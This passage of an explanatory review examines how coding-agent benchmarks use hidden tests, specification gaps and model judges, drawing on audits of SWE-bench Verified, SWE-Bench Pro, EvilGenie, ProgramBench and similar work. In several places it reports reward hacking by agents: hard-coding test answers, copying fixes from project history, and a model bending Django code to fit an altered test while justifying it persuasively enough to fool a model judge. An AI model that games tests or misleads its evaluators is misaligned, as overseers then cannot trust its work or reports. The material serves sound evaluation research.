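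That reply answers a complaint about unfair tests, but it doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent can fail a fair test without cheating, simply because the task is too hard. Zhao and colleagues concede much of this in their case studies. They say the database with separate feature code was not deliberate reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare compared with failures to combine features or handle unusual cases. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states explicitly that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking.

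Differences between models also suggest that Δ partly measures ability. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, but more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, where an agent could pass only by violating the specification. If both benchmarks mainly measured willingness to exploit tests, the two trends would probably run in the same direction.

The earlier two-set calculation, which compares pass rates without visible tests (*a₀*, *b₀*) and with them (*a₁*, *b₁*), helps to separate these causes. If set A is the visible suite and set B the hidden one, then:

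Δ = *a₁* − *b₁* = (*a₀* − *b₀*) + [(*a₁* − *a₀*) − (*b₁* − *b₀*)]

The part in round brackets, *a₀* − *b₀*, is the difference in difficulty before the agent sees any tests. The part in square brackets is how much more the agent gains on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, which may be a sign of fitting. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the single-feature tests and 40% of the combination tests without visible tests, and 100% and 60% with them. The gap is 40 points, but 30 of those are because the hidden tests are harder. Only ten come from the larger gain on the visible tests, and seeing those tests also raised the agent's hidden score by 20 points.

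*SpecBench* reports the pass rates with visible tests but has no matching condition without them, so nobody can make this division for its results. A small Δ can also mislead, so it has to be read alongside the hidden pass rate. A program that fails every test in both suites has a Δ of zero, as did some of the C compilers that didn't work at all.

Zhao and colleagues tested what the agents were missing by adding tests of feature combinations to the visible suite while keeping the hidden suite the same. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to nine, which suggests that the agent could combine the features once it had tests to guide it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several others it barely changed, probably because the combinations were hard to build. Showing more tests worked well for the database at least, which is evidence against hiding all of them.

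A large gap between public and held-out scores can still be a useful warning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and compared their scores on the two. Most runs did at least slightly worse on the held-out data, but the typical drop was much larger in runs that a model judge had labelled as reward hacking. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so its labels don't independently confirm that large gaps indicate reward hacking. The results do suggest that evaluators should expect small gaps and investigate large ones.

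Hidden tests can also uncover requirements that developers forgot to test. Zhao and colleagues ran their SpecBench tests for C compilers on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision with the help of a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The suite used to build the compiler contained only valid programs, so its developers had never tested whether it rejected invalid ones.

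The compiler that Zhao and colleagues present as another example of reward hacking seems better described as a case of an untested requirement. It also complicates their defence of the hidden tests, because 61 of the task's 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code, which is a different skill from combining features that the visible tests already cover. These tests may still be fair, since a full definition of C requires a compiler to reject such programs, but an agent that relied on the visible tests would have had little warning.

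### Hidden tests compared with a model judge

To catch cheating, an evaluator could leave the tests visible and ask another model to inspect the finished code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared this approach with hidden tests on 154 hard contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a script for running tests and most of the test cases, all of which it could read or change. The researchers secretly held back 30% of the cases for each problem, up to ten.

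They then looked for reward hacking with the hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and model judges that read the problem and the final solution. A person reviewed the suspicious cases. Among the solutions from Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 14 passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test:

| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A rough rule that worked only on some inputs | 3 |
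| A correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| A missed unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 were honest mistakes. The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. In three cases, Claude Code's program passed every visible and hidden test but relied on a rough rule instead of solving the problem in general.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with clear specifications, it made one false accusation and missed no known case of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the hidden tests added very little to what the judge could find. But they had only 12 confirmed cases and didn't manually check every solution that all the methods had cleared.

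The weak result is probably due partly to how the hidden tests were chosen. They were a random sample from the same pool as the visible tests, so a gap in the pool was likely to affect both sets. For example, a program that prints 0 for every large input will escape detection if 0 is the right answer for most of the large inputs in the pool. SpecBench's hidden tests check different uses of the software, so they have a better chance of exposing a program built around the visible tests.

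Model judges also catch cheating more easily on contest problems, whose solutions are short. Zhong and colleagues found that their judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on altered contest problems but only 42 to 65% on altered SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated database settings. Claude Opus 4.1 made the code prefer an outdated setting because the altered test required it, and justified this as backward compatibility. The judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. A hidden test of the behaviour the task asked for would have failed this code, however persuasive the explanation.

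Gabor and colleagues still see a use for hidden tests. They are usually cheaper to run than a judge, and persuasive text in the code can't change their results. In *EvilGenie*, no hard-coded solution to a clearly specified problem passed all the hidden tests, so the tests could filter solutions before a judge reviews them.

Neither method can fix a bad test. Nine of the contest problems were ambiguous, usually because several answers were correct and the tests accepted only one. In one problem, any positive whole number paired with 1 was a valid answer for the input 1, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded test answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. Hiding the tests would have prevented the hard-coding, but in the example above the agent would have had to guess 20250126, and almost any correct program would have failed.

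## The case for stating every requirement and hiding only the test cases

The contest problem whose test accepted only 20250126 and 1 was unfair because it had more than one valid answer and didn't specify which one the test would accept. Some benchmark builders conclude that an evaluator may hide the test inputs, so that agents can't fit their code to them, as long as the agent can find every requirement those inputs check.

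### Unseen inputs and unannounced requirements

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *RELIC* that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification requires a program to handle all valid JSON, a common text format for data, then a JSON file the agent has never seen is a fair hidden test. If the specification requires JSON and CSV, but the tests also cover YAML, a third format, the evaluator has added a requirement. A test that accepts only one exact sentence in an error log also adds a requirement if the specification only required a log, much like the error message in the music player example.

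The rule comes from an audit of CooperBench, a benchmark that Du and colleagues used to evaluate Relic, a system for organising teams of coding agents. In CooperBench, two agents add interacting features to one repository. It has 652 pairs of features, and a pair counts as solved only if the code passes the hidden tests for both. The auditors compared what the tests enforced with what the specification supported and found 38 problems. Because a single faulty feature appears in several pairs, these problems affected 183 pairs, or 28% of the benchmark.

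| Project | What the specification gave the agent | What the hidden tests required | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Support for JSON and CSV | Support for YAML too | Definite defect |
| tiktoken | A parameter named `compress` | A parameter named `compression` | Definite defect |
| Click | A request to handle errors | The exact text "Editing failed" | Definite defect |
| Outlines | Permission to use colons or hyphens as separators | Rejection of text that mixes the two | Ambiguity |
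| dirty-equals | No rule on when an invalid hash algorithm should fail | An immediate `ValueError` | Ambiguity |

Du and colleagues had a stake in the outcome. Dropping the affected pairs raised Relic's score from 63.0% to 79.1%, a bigger rise than for any of the three systems they compared it with. They dropped the same pairs for every system, but the ranking depended on which pairs they dropped. On all the pairs with a verdict, Relic was half a point behind a rival in which a lead agent directs the work. It led by 0.9 points once the auditors removed the definite defects, and by 4.7 once they also removed the ambiguous cases and a few others. Few people would defend a test that calls `compression` when the specification says `compress`, but whether a careful reader could have settled the ambiguous cases is a matter of judgement, as it was for "90" in the music player example.

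### Writing the specification from the hidden tests

A benchmark builder who already has the tests can use them to write the specification. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 73 tasks, each of which extends one feature of an existing project over two to ten stages. Every stage has a reference patch from the project's history and a set of fail-to-pass tests. Claude Sonnet 5 read both and wrote a requirements document and an interface contract. The requirements document describes the behaviour and the conditions that the finished work must meet. The interface contract lists the names, function signatures, constants and error messages that other code needs to use the feature. The agent under evaluation receives these documents but never sees the patch or the tests.

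For the music player, such a contract would specify the file, the function name, the error type and the wording of the error message, so the agent that wrote "no unit given" would have broken a stated requirement.

Even a model that had read the tests left details out of the documents. Wang and colleagues scanned 100 candidate tasks for identifiers that appeared in the tests but not in the documents, so that they could revise the documents. Then they had several models attempt the tasks and studied the runs to separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the task. The team dropped five tasks whose tests still required unspecified behaviour, then manually checked the remaining documents and tests.

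To see how well this worked, the first author examined 60 stages that agents had failed even though their own checks covered every stated criterion and passed. In 34 stages, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code violated. In 12 the specification implied it, and in the other 14 it followed from code already in the repository. It is a good result that every expectation had a basis, though someone who already knows what a test expects will find the clue in the repository more easily than an agent that doesn't.

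Agents can also fail to implement requirements that the documents state. In 228 of the failed stages, the agent's work kept the hidden tests from compiling, most often because of mismatched interfaces. Of the names missing from the code, 44.1% appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one.

### Rejecting tests that the specification does not support

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *BACKENDFORGE*, from the specification to the tests. Each of their 56 tasks asks for a backend service, the part of an application that runs on a server, stores data and answers requests. The agent gets a prose specification and an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable list of the requests the service must accept and the responses it must return. The tasks are based on real open-source applications, but Guo and colleagues rewrote the interfaces and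 rules so copying the original code wouldn't help.

Suppose a user asks such a service to delete something that doesn't exist. The service could reasonably return the status code 404, for "not found", or 204, which signals success, since the item is gone either way. If the documents don't specify which code to return, a test that accepts only one of them adds a hidden requirement.

To keep such tests out, Guo and colleagues first had a test agent draft tests from the two documents and a review agent discard any that guessed at undocumented behaviour. This produced 7,250 tests. A code agent then wrote a reference service that passed them, and the search for harder tests began:

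1. The test agent proposes a new test and cites the passages in the documents that support it.
2. The system runs the test on the reference service. If the service passes, the system discards the test, since it has revealed nothing.
3. If the service fails, the review agent looks for support in the documents. It rejects the test if the behaviour is undocumented or the documents allow more than one status code.
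4. If the test survives, the code agent repairs the reference service. It may not touch the documents or the test.
5. The test joins the suite once the repaired service passes it along with every earlier test.

This loop added 640 tests. The review agent rejected 113, mostly because they read too much into the task, asserted things the documents didn't support, or exposed a gap in the documents. The additions made the suite only 8.8% longer, but the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 55.4% to 28.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 58.9% to 17.9%. Hidden tests can evidently become much harder without adding requirements.

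The safeguard depends on how well a language model reads a specification. In the loop, the reviewer gets some help because it sees a test only after two other agents, working from the same documents, have disagreed about what the service should do. The original 7,250 tests were not filtered this way. If the reviewer missed a misreading in one of them, the code agent would have built the same misreading into the reference service.

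### A program to run in place of a document to read

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used a working program as most of the specification. They took 200 open-source command-line tools, from small utilities to the database SQLite, and had agents compile each one, write tests that record its behaviour, and strip the source code and implementation details from the documentation. The agent under evaluation receives the compiled program, its usage instructions, and any sample files it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as images. It must write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way.

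File permissions let the agent run the original program but not read it, and the agent has no internet access. The evaluator also deletes any copy of the original before scoring, so the agent can't pass by submitting a thin wrapper around it. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain option. The agent has to think of the question, but it always gets an exact answer.

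In the four models that Yang and colleagues analysed closely, probing the original program took between 22.6% of turns (Claude Opus 4.7) and 34.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), second only to writing code. GPT 5.4 typically ran only 17 commands in total, which works out at roughly four to six probes, against a median of 770 hidden tests per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically ran 868 commands, so it must have probed a couple of hundred times. Opus 4.7 still came slightly closer to complete solutions than Sonnet 4.6 with far fewer commands, so the quantity of probing wasn't enough by itself. *SpecFirst* (2026) makes probing a separate step, in which an agent uses the program to draw up a specification.

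When the benchmark launched in May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any task. GPT-5.5 solved one task about a week later, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026).

Yang and colleagues defend the difficulty as fair because every test records something the original program does consistently, so an agent could discover the expected result by running the same command. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* disputes this, reporting that the tests for seqtk, a computational biology tool, cover two subcommands missing from the agent's documentation.

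The case also exposes a weakness in the claim that a runnable program is a complete specification. An agent could learn what either subcommand does by typing its name, but even a careful reader would have no reason to type it. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the extreme example of a program that behaves differently when it receives one secret string. Yang and colleagues accept that a test of that behavior would be unfair, but reply that well-maintained programs document their functions.

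A few example inputs can narrow an agent's search for the behaviour it must reproduce. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation organisation METR, also asks agents to rebuild programs they can run but not read, and hides some of its tests. But it gives agents example test inputs, which Epoch AI says help show how much of the program they have to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 gotree tests. MirrorCode chooses its programs differently and allows agents much larger budgets than ProgramBench, so the examples alone don't explain these results.

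### What each method gives back

Hiding a test deprives the agent of four kinds of information, and the three benchmarks restore different parts of it.

| What a visible test provides | FeatureArc | BackendForge | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and interfaces | Yes, in the interface contract | Yes, in the OpenAPI file | Yes, in the documentation; the tests use no internal names |
| The exact meaning of the request | Mostly, in the criteria, constants and error messages | Mostly, and the reviewer removes tests where the meaning stays open | Yes, for any input the agent thinks of trying |
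| Protection of existing behaviour | Little; the agent needs older tests or its own | Not needed, since the service is new | Partly, because the agent can keep comparing its program with the original |
| A signal that the work is done | No | No, except in a variant with a pass-or-fail tool | No; agreement on a few inputs may not extend to others |

In 98.1% of the ProgramBench runs, the agent chose to submit its program with time and turns to spare, and every one of those programs was still failing tests. Even with a complete specification, an agent that can't see the tests has to work out for itself whether its program meets the requirements.

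### Whether the contract gives the tests away

One could object that FeatureArc's documents restate the hidden tests in prose. A model reads the tests and writes down what they check, so an agent that follows the documents may still be writing code to fit the tests.

This is a problem if the documents list only test cases and not the rule behind them. If a contract for the music player listed only "1h30m gives 5400" and "90 raises this error", an agent could write the same fake function it could write after reading the test file. If the contract instead gave the rule that a number without a unit raises a `ValueError` with a certain message followed by the input, the agent would know the wording but not which strings the evaluator will try. A simple check is whether someone could write new tests, such as "45" or "2h", from the contract alone. If it supports only the existing tests, it has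 leaked them.

Wang and colleagues aim for documents that convey the behaviour without revealing the code. Their agents couldn't succeed just by copying. The ten they evaluated passed 62.7% of first stages between them, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6%. These pass rates are only weak evidence that the documents don't leak the code, since a task can stay hard even when its documents reveal too much.

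A specification that a model derives from the tests may also omit behaviour the developers never tested, however carefully it is worded, and then neither the agent nor the evaluator will notice the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 read the reference patches as well as the tests, which may have filled some of these gaps. Claude's C Compiler had a gap of this kind for invalid programs. BackendForge is less exposed to this problem because the specification comes first and the tests have to cite it.

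### Cost, and requests that are never complete

Stating every requirement takes work. CooperBench was already in use when Du and colleagues found 38 problems in it. FeatureArc needed a model to write the documents, an automatic scan, trial runs and a manual review. To limit the human work, its builders left most of the writing and checking to models and had people make the final decisions.

A runnable program saves the builder from writing most of the specification, but much of the effort then goes into the tests. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks that the company Vetto built in the same way, uses up to 15 independent test-writing runs by five models for each program. Model judges and repair agents then review and fix the results in repeated rounds, and human reviewers settle the unclear cases. Vetto has a product to promote, but its procedure gives an idea of how much work fair testing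 takes at this scale.

Long specifications might also overwhelm agents. In FeatureArc the effect looks modest. At later stages where everything before had passed, agents passed the new tests 75.0% of the time when the specifications so far totaled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% when they exceeded 8,000. Some of that difference may reflect harder tasks.

The more serious objection is that nobody states every requirement when writing to a coding agent. At Tencent, where several of FeatureArc's builders work, 43.5% of 8,728 sessions with coding tools included a follow-up from the user. A model classified 30.1% of the first follow-ups as adding a constraint and 19.7% as clarifying a requirement. Those users had left something out and supplied it after seeing what the agent had done. ProgramBench also differs from ordinary work. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) objects that hardly any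 developer outside reverse engineering has a finished copy of the program they are about to write.

Guo and colleagues concede that vague requests would be more realistic. But they argue that an agent given one could fail by misreading the request, designing a different interface or writing faulty code, and that no one could tell which from the score. They chose to measure only whether an agent can build what a clear contract describes. Their reason is sound, but the design makes a high score on BackendForge weak evidence of how the same agent would handle a two-line request.

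Yang and colleagues answer differently, comparing the original program to a product manager whom developers can ask when their instructions are incomplete. The comparison fails for unimportant details, because a product manager can tell a developer that any sensible error message will do, whereas the original program can only display its own. Yang and colleagues treat all the program's consistent behaviour as fair to test. They argue that separating meaningful behaviour from accidents is too subjective to do for 200 programs, since the eighth decimal place of a result might be irrelevant in one application and vital for calculating a satellite's path in another.

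## Whether hidden tests demand what the specification never says

People can disagree about whether it is fair to test the eighth decimal place of a result, but part of the argument over hidden tests is factual. An agent that fails them either had the information it needed and made a mistake, or lacked that information. In 2026, several groups tried to count the cases where information was missing. Their rates range from almost none of a benchmark's tasks to 59% of the tasks examined, largely because the groups counted different things.

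The share of tasks whose specification omits a name the tests require can differ from the share of failures caused by such omissions. An agent can guess the name and pass, or it can fail because its code was wrong anyway.

### Names and paths that only the tests contain

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the kind of gap that is easiest to check, where the specification omits a name, a file's location or the exact text of a message.

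Ding wrote an audit program that examines tests in five programming languages without running them. It lists every name, path and literal value (one written directly into the code, such as the wording of an error message) that each scored test depends on, and classifies each by whether the agent could have known it. In the music player example, an ideal audit would list `parse_duration`, `player/timefmt.py` and the message about a missing unit, and report only the message as a gap. On examples that Ding had held back for checking, 89.2% of the audit's reports were right (its precision), and it found 92.9% of the real cases (its recall).

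Ding mainly studied *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark that reconstructs a project's history as a series of milestones and has agents implement them in order. Models that solved over 80% of isolated tasks scored at most 38% in this setting. *SWE-Milestone* attributes the drop to weak long-term maintenance and errors that carry forward. Missing names may also explain some of the failures, because 25 of the 98 graded milestones had at least one test that depended on a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer.

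Ding then compared how often build units failed in 35 published runs. A build unit is a part of a program that a compiler processes together, so one undefined name can stop all its tests from running. Units with a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, and comparable units without one failed in 48.4%. If the affected units would otherwise have failed at the lower rate, the hidden names and paths caused about 40% of their failures (32.2 of the 80.6 points), and the agents' other mistakes caused the rest.

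That estimate assumes the two groups were equally difficult, but a change that introduces many new names may also be harder in other ways. Ding avoided this problem in a second experiment by withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution, which otherwise passes. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. So one unguessable name is almost always enough to fail a unit, even if the rest of the code is correct.

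Agents still passed in nearly a fifth of the runs on affected units. Mistakes in the audit may explain a few of these passes, but Ding also found that the gaps favour agents that reproduce the original project's names. Such an agent may be good at choosing names, or it may have seen the project during training.

Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the agents, probably because the specification omitted the same names for all of them. The omissions therefore matter little for choosing between two agents on the leaderboard, but they matter more for judging how much of a project an agent can build, because scores within individual repositories did shift.

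Across four more benchmarks, the share of tasks with gaps seemed to depend on where the specifications came from. Gaps affected a third or more of the tasks when the specifications were release notes or summaries written by a language model, and almost none when the builders had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. A release note tells users what has changed, and users don't need to know what a developer called an internal constant. The problem arises when a builder takes the tests from one place and the description from another without checking that they match, and hiding the tests doesn't cause it by itself.

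Even builders who write their own instructions can miss a gap. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs that answered questions from Eurostat data. The instructions required six named output fields and the use of Eurostat's codes. Following them, the programs labelled a country in a ranking with `geo` and gave units as codes such as `CP_MEUR`. The scoring program accepted only the label `code` and the words "million euro", though the instructions required neither. After the first run, the researchers added the missing requirements to the instructions and repeated the experiment with the same tasks, model and scoring program.

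Ding's figure of 25 milestones covers only names and paths, not exact messages. This kind of audit also can't detect disagreements about behaviour, such as whether "90" is a valid duration. Someone has to judge what the request means to find those.

### Narrow tests and incomplete requests

A gap between the hidden tests and the specification can be the fault of the test or of the request, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) has an example of each. The test is at fault in a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for diagrams to show the types of variables. The hidden tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote but the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI calls this a narrow test, since an agent can draw the diagrams correctly without that helper and still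 fail at the import line.

The other example, which OpenAI calls a wide test, comes from SymPy. The issue reported that `nthroot_mod` missed a root of zero, but the original pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three. Agents often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

The right repair for each task depends on whether the person asking for the software would care about the missing detail. For pylint, a builder should test the diagram, not the helper. Adding `get_annotation` to the request would make the task solvable, but it would turn one developer's internal choice into a requirement. The SymPy tests check results that users do want, so the builder could add the two missing bug reports to the request.

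OpenAI found these examples when it audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other problems.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected the hard tasks. That rate corresponds to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The benchmark-wide share would be higher if some of the tasks o3 usually solved were also faulty.

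The audit also showed how a model can pass a test whose requirements are missing from the problem statement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so it succeeded partly because the missing information was in its training data. Training data may also explain Ding's finding about agents that reproduce original names.

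### OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to give agents more information about each task. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* explains that human experts turned each project's records into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and added an interface description where needed. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI published a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

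An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two separate ways. In the first, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks faulty (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and their reviews identified 249 as faulty (34.1%). The 445 tasks that the filter passed received neither review.

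OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, renaming its earlier categories of narrow and wide tests:

| Fault | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, formerly "narrow" | They enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt, formerly "wide" | It omits requirements that the tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
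| Low-coverage tests | They don't fully check the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Work that follows the prompt fails |

In OpenAI's example of a contradiction, a function turns table of contents entries into formatted text. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary. The prompt specifies the exact spacing and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help an agent pass them.

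Low-coverage tests don't cause correct programs to fail, and they account for most of the difference between the two reviews. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Excluding those tasks, the engineers found faults in 24.7% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review found them in 23.3%. These figures are rough because a task could have several faults, but both reviews suggest that about a quarter of the tasks could reject correct work.

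Agents can pass some faulty tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks were faulty, the faulty tasks that models passed made up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Weak tests could account for about half of those passes, but the rest must have been on tasks with strict tests or bad prompts. An agent might have guessed or remembered the missing detail, or found it in the project's history. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the correct fix from that history.

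SWE-Bench Pro also gave agents a lot of information they didn't need. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) found that the tests and the solution share an average of 1.2 names per task. The benchmark's descriptions disclosed 17.2. A long list of names can therefore reveal much of the solution's structure and still omit the requirement that decides the score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an attempt to repair both problems. One audit compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, looking for missing requirements and for details copied from the solution. A second audit ran four combinations of agent and model on every task, and a model judge attributed each failure to either the agent or the task. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, the same number as OpenAI's agent-assisted review, though not necessarily the same tasks. The builders repaired some tasks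 and discarded others, leaving 642.

### A judge for overspecified tests

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to detect unfair tests without a long investigation of each task. Their method starts by imagining several competent developers who know the repository and have read the specification, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Each writes a correct fix. If any reasonable fix would fail the tests, the task is overspecified.

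A model judge answers this question with a score:

| Score | What the fail-to-pass tests check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the specification describes, almost word for word |
| 2 | Only additions that a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or order |
| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an unmentioned name |

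The music player's test of an exact error message would probably score 3. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately, and the method flags a task only if both score it 3 or higher.

One flagged task from Django concerns a date field that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the function to return the text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. For other invalid dates, the existing code returns whatever the user submitted. An agent that studied the repository and followed that example would fix the crash but fail the test.

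To check the judges, Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks with known labels. The overspecified group contained 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified because all three annotators thought the tests would probably reject valid fixes, and 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another project had repaired because their tests were too narrow. All the annotators had approved the tests for the other 157 tasks, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved them with differing code. Aggarwal and Hu developed their prompt on 138 tasks and scored the remaining 206 once.

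On those 206 tasks, the two judges together flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 97% of the overspecified tasks from OpenAI's annotators but 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, where longer instructions make it harder to decide what an agent has been told. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair. Using a second judge helped mainly as a check on GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged 18% of the sound tasks by itself.

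These labelled tasks were probably easier to judge than most, because annotators had agreed about many of them and a debatable case such as "90" would rarely have qualified. The two judges' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 on the 206 tasks but only about 0.6 on the full benchmarks. The judges also didn't see the repository, so they may have treated a detail as unspecified when nearby code would have settled it.

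The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap was still over 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty.

A low pass rate doesn't show that the failed programs were correct. Running more tests doesn't determine whether they were, because a failure on some input doesn't show that the specification entails the expected result, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the excessive requirements in the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed.

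Some of those patches may have passed because the new tests were too lenient. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches there passed too. Suppose all of that 29% were wrong and the loosened tests were equally lenient on flagged tasks. If *x* is the share of the 2,186 patches that were really correct, then:

*x* + 0.29 × (1 − *x*) = 0.61

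This gives an *x* of about 45%. Even on that more cautious estimate, the original tests rejected nearly a thousand correct patches. However, Claude Opus 5.5 helped choose the flagged tasks and rewrote their tests, so the regrading isn't fully independent of the judging.

### Different meanings of "underspecified"

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 29 of the 113 tasks (26%) in DeepSWE, a recent benchmark, as underspecified. Ding's 25 of 98 milestones is also 26%, but the two figures describe nearly opposite situations.

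TestJack mainly studies tests that let incorrect programs pass. One agent compares a passing program with the prompt, writes new tests for requirements the program may have missed, and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second agent rejects any test the prompt doesn't support. Across five benchmarks, TestJack found violated requirements in 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts.

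Yao and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it only implies some behaviour, the reference solution implements that behaviour, and no official test checks it. In one DeepSWE task, an agent adds an option for writing results to a file, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The prompt doesn't make clear what should happen when the file path contains a colon. Many agents' programs can't handle such a path but still pass, because no official test includes one.

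The formal definition makes the difference clear. Yao and colleagues write *B*(*T₀*) for the behaviour that the official tests check, *B*(*P*) for what the prompt requires, including what it implies, and *B*(*G*) for everything the reference solution does. They assume that:

*B*(*T₀*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also in what is on its right, so the first part assumes that the tests check only what the prompt requires. A specification gap is a behaviour in *B*(*T₀*) but outside *B*(*P*), so TestJack's assumptions rule out the gaps Ding set out to count. TestJack's 29 tasks show how often a prompt is ambiguous, but they can't explain why an agent failed the official tests.

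The other audits differ too, in which tasks they examined and how much they counted as a fault:

| Audit | What it counted | Rate | Could the fault make correct work fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, SWE-Milestone | Milestones whose tests need an unstated name or path that an agent couldn't infer | 25 of 98 (26%) | Yes |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests or descriptions among tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% of 138 | Usually |
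| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | Any of four kinds of fault, including weak tests | 200 or 249 of 731 (27% or 34%) | Yes, except for weak tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks whose tests would reject some reasonable fix | 117 of 500 (23%) | Yes |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro | The same | 258 of 731 (35%) | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | Tasks with implied behaviour that no official test checks | 29 of 113 (26%) | No |

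Aggarwal and Hu's category includes both narrow and wide tests, so a builder can't tell from it whether to loosen the test or complete the request. The 34% from OpenAI's engineers includes weak tests. Without those, the engineers' figure is about a quarter, which is the fairer comparison for Aggarwal and Hu's 35% on SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu's judges covered every task and couldn't consult the repository, which may be why their rate is higher.

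### How many failures the gaps explain

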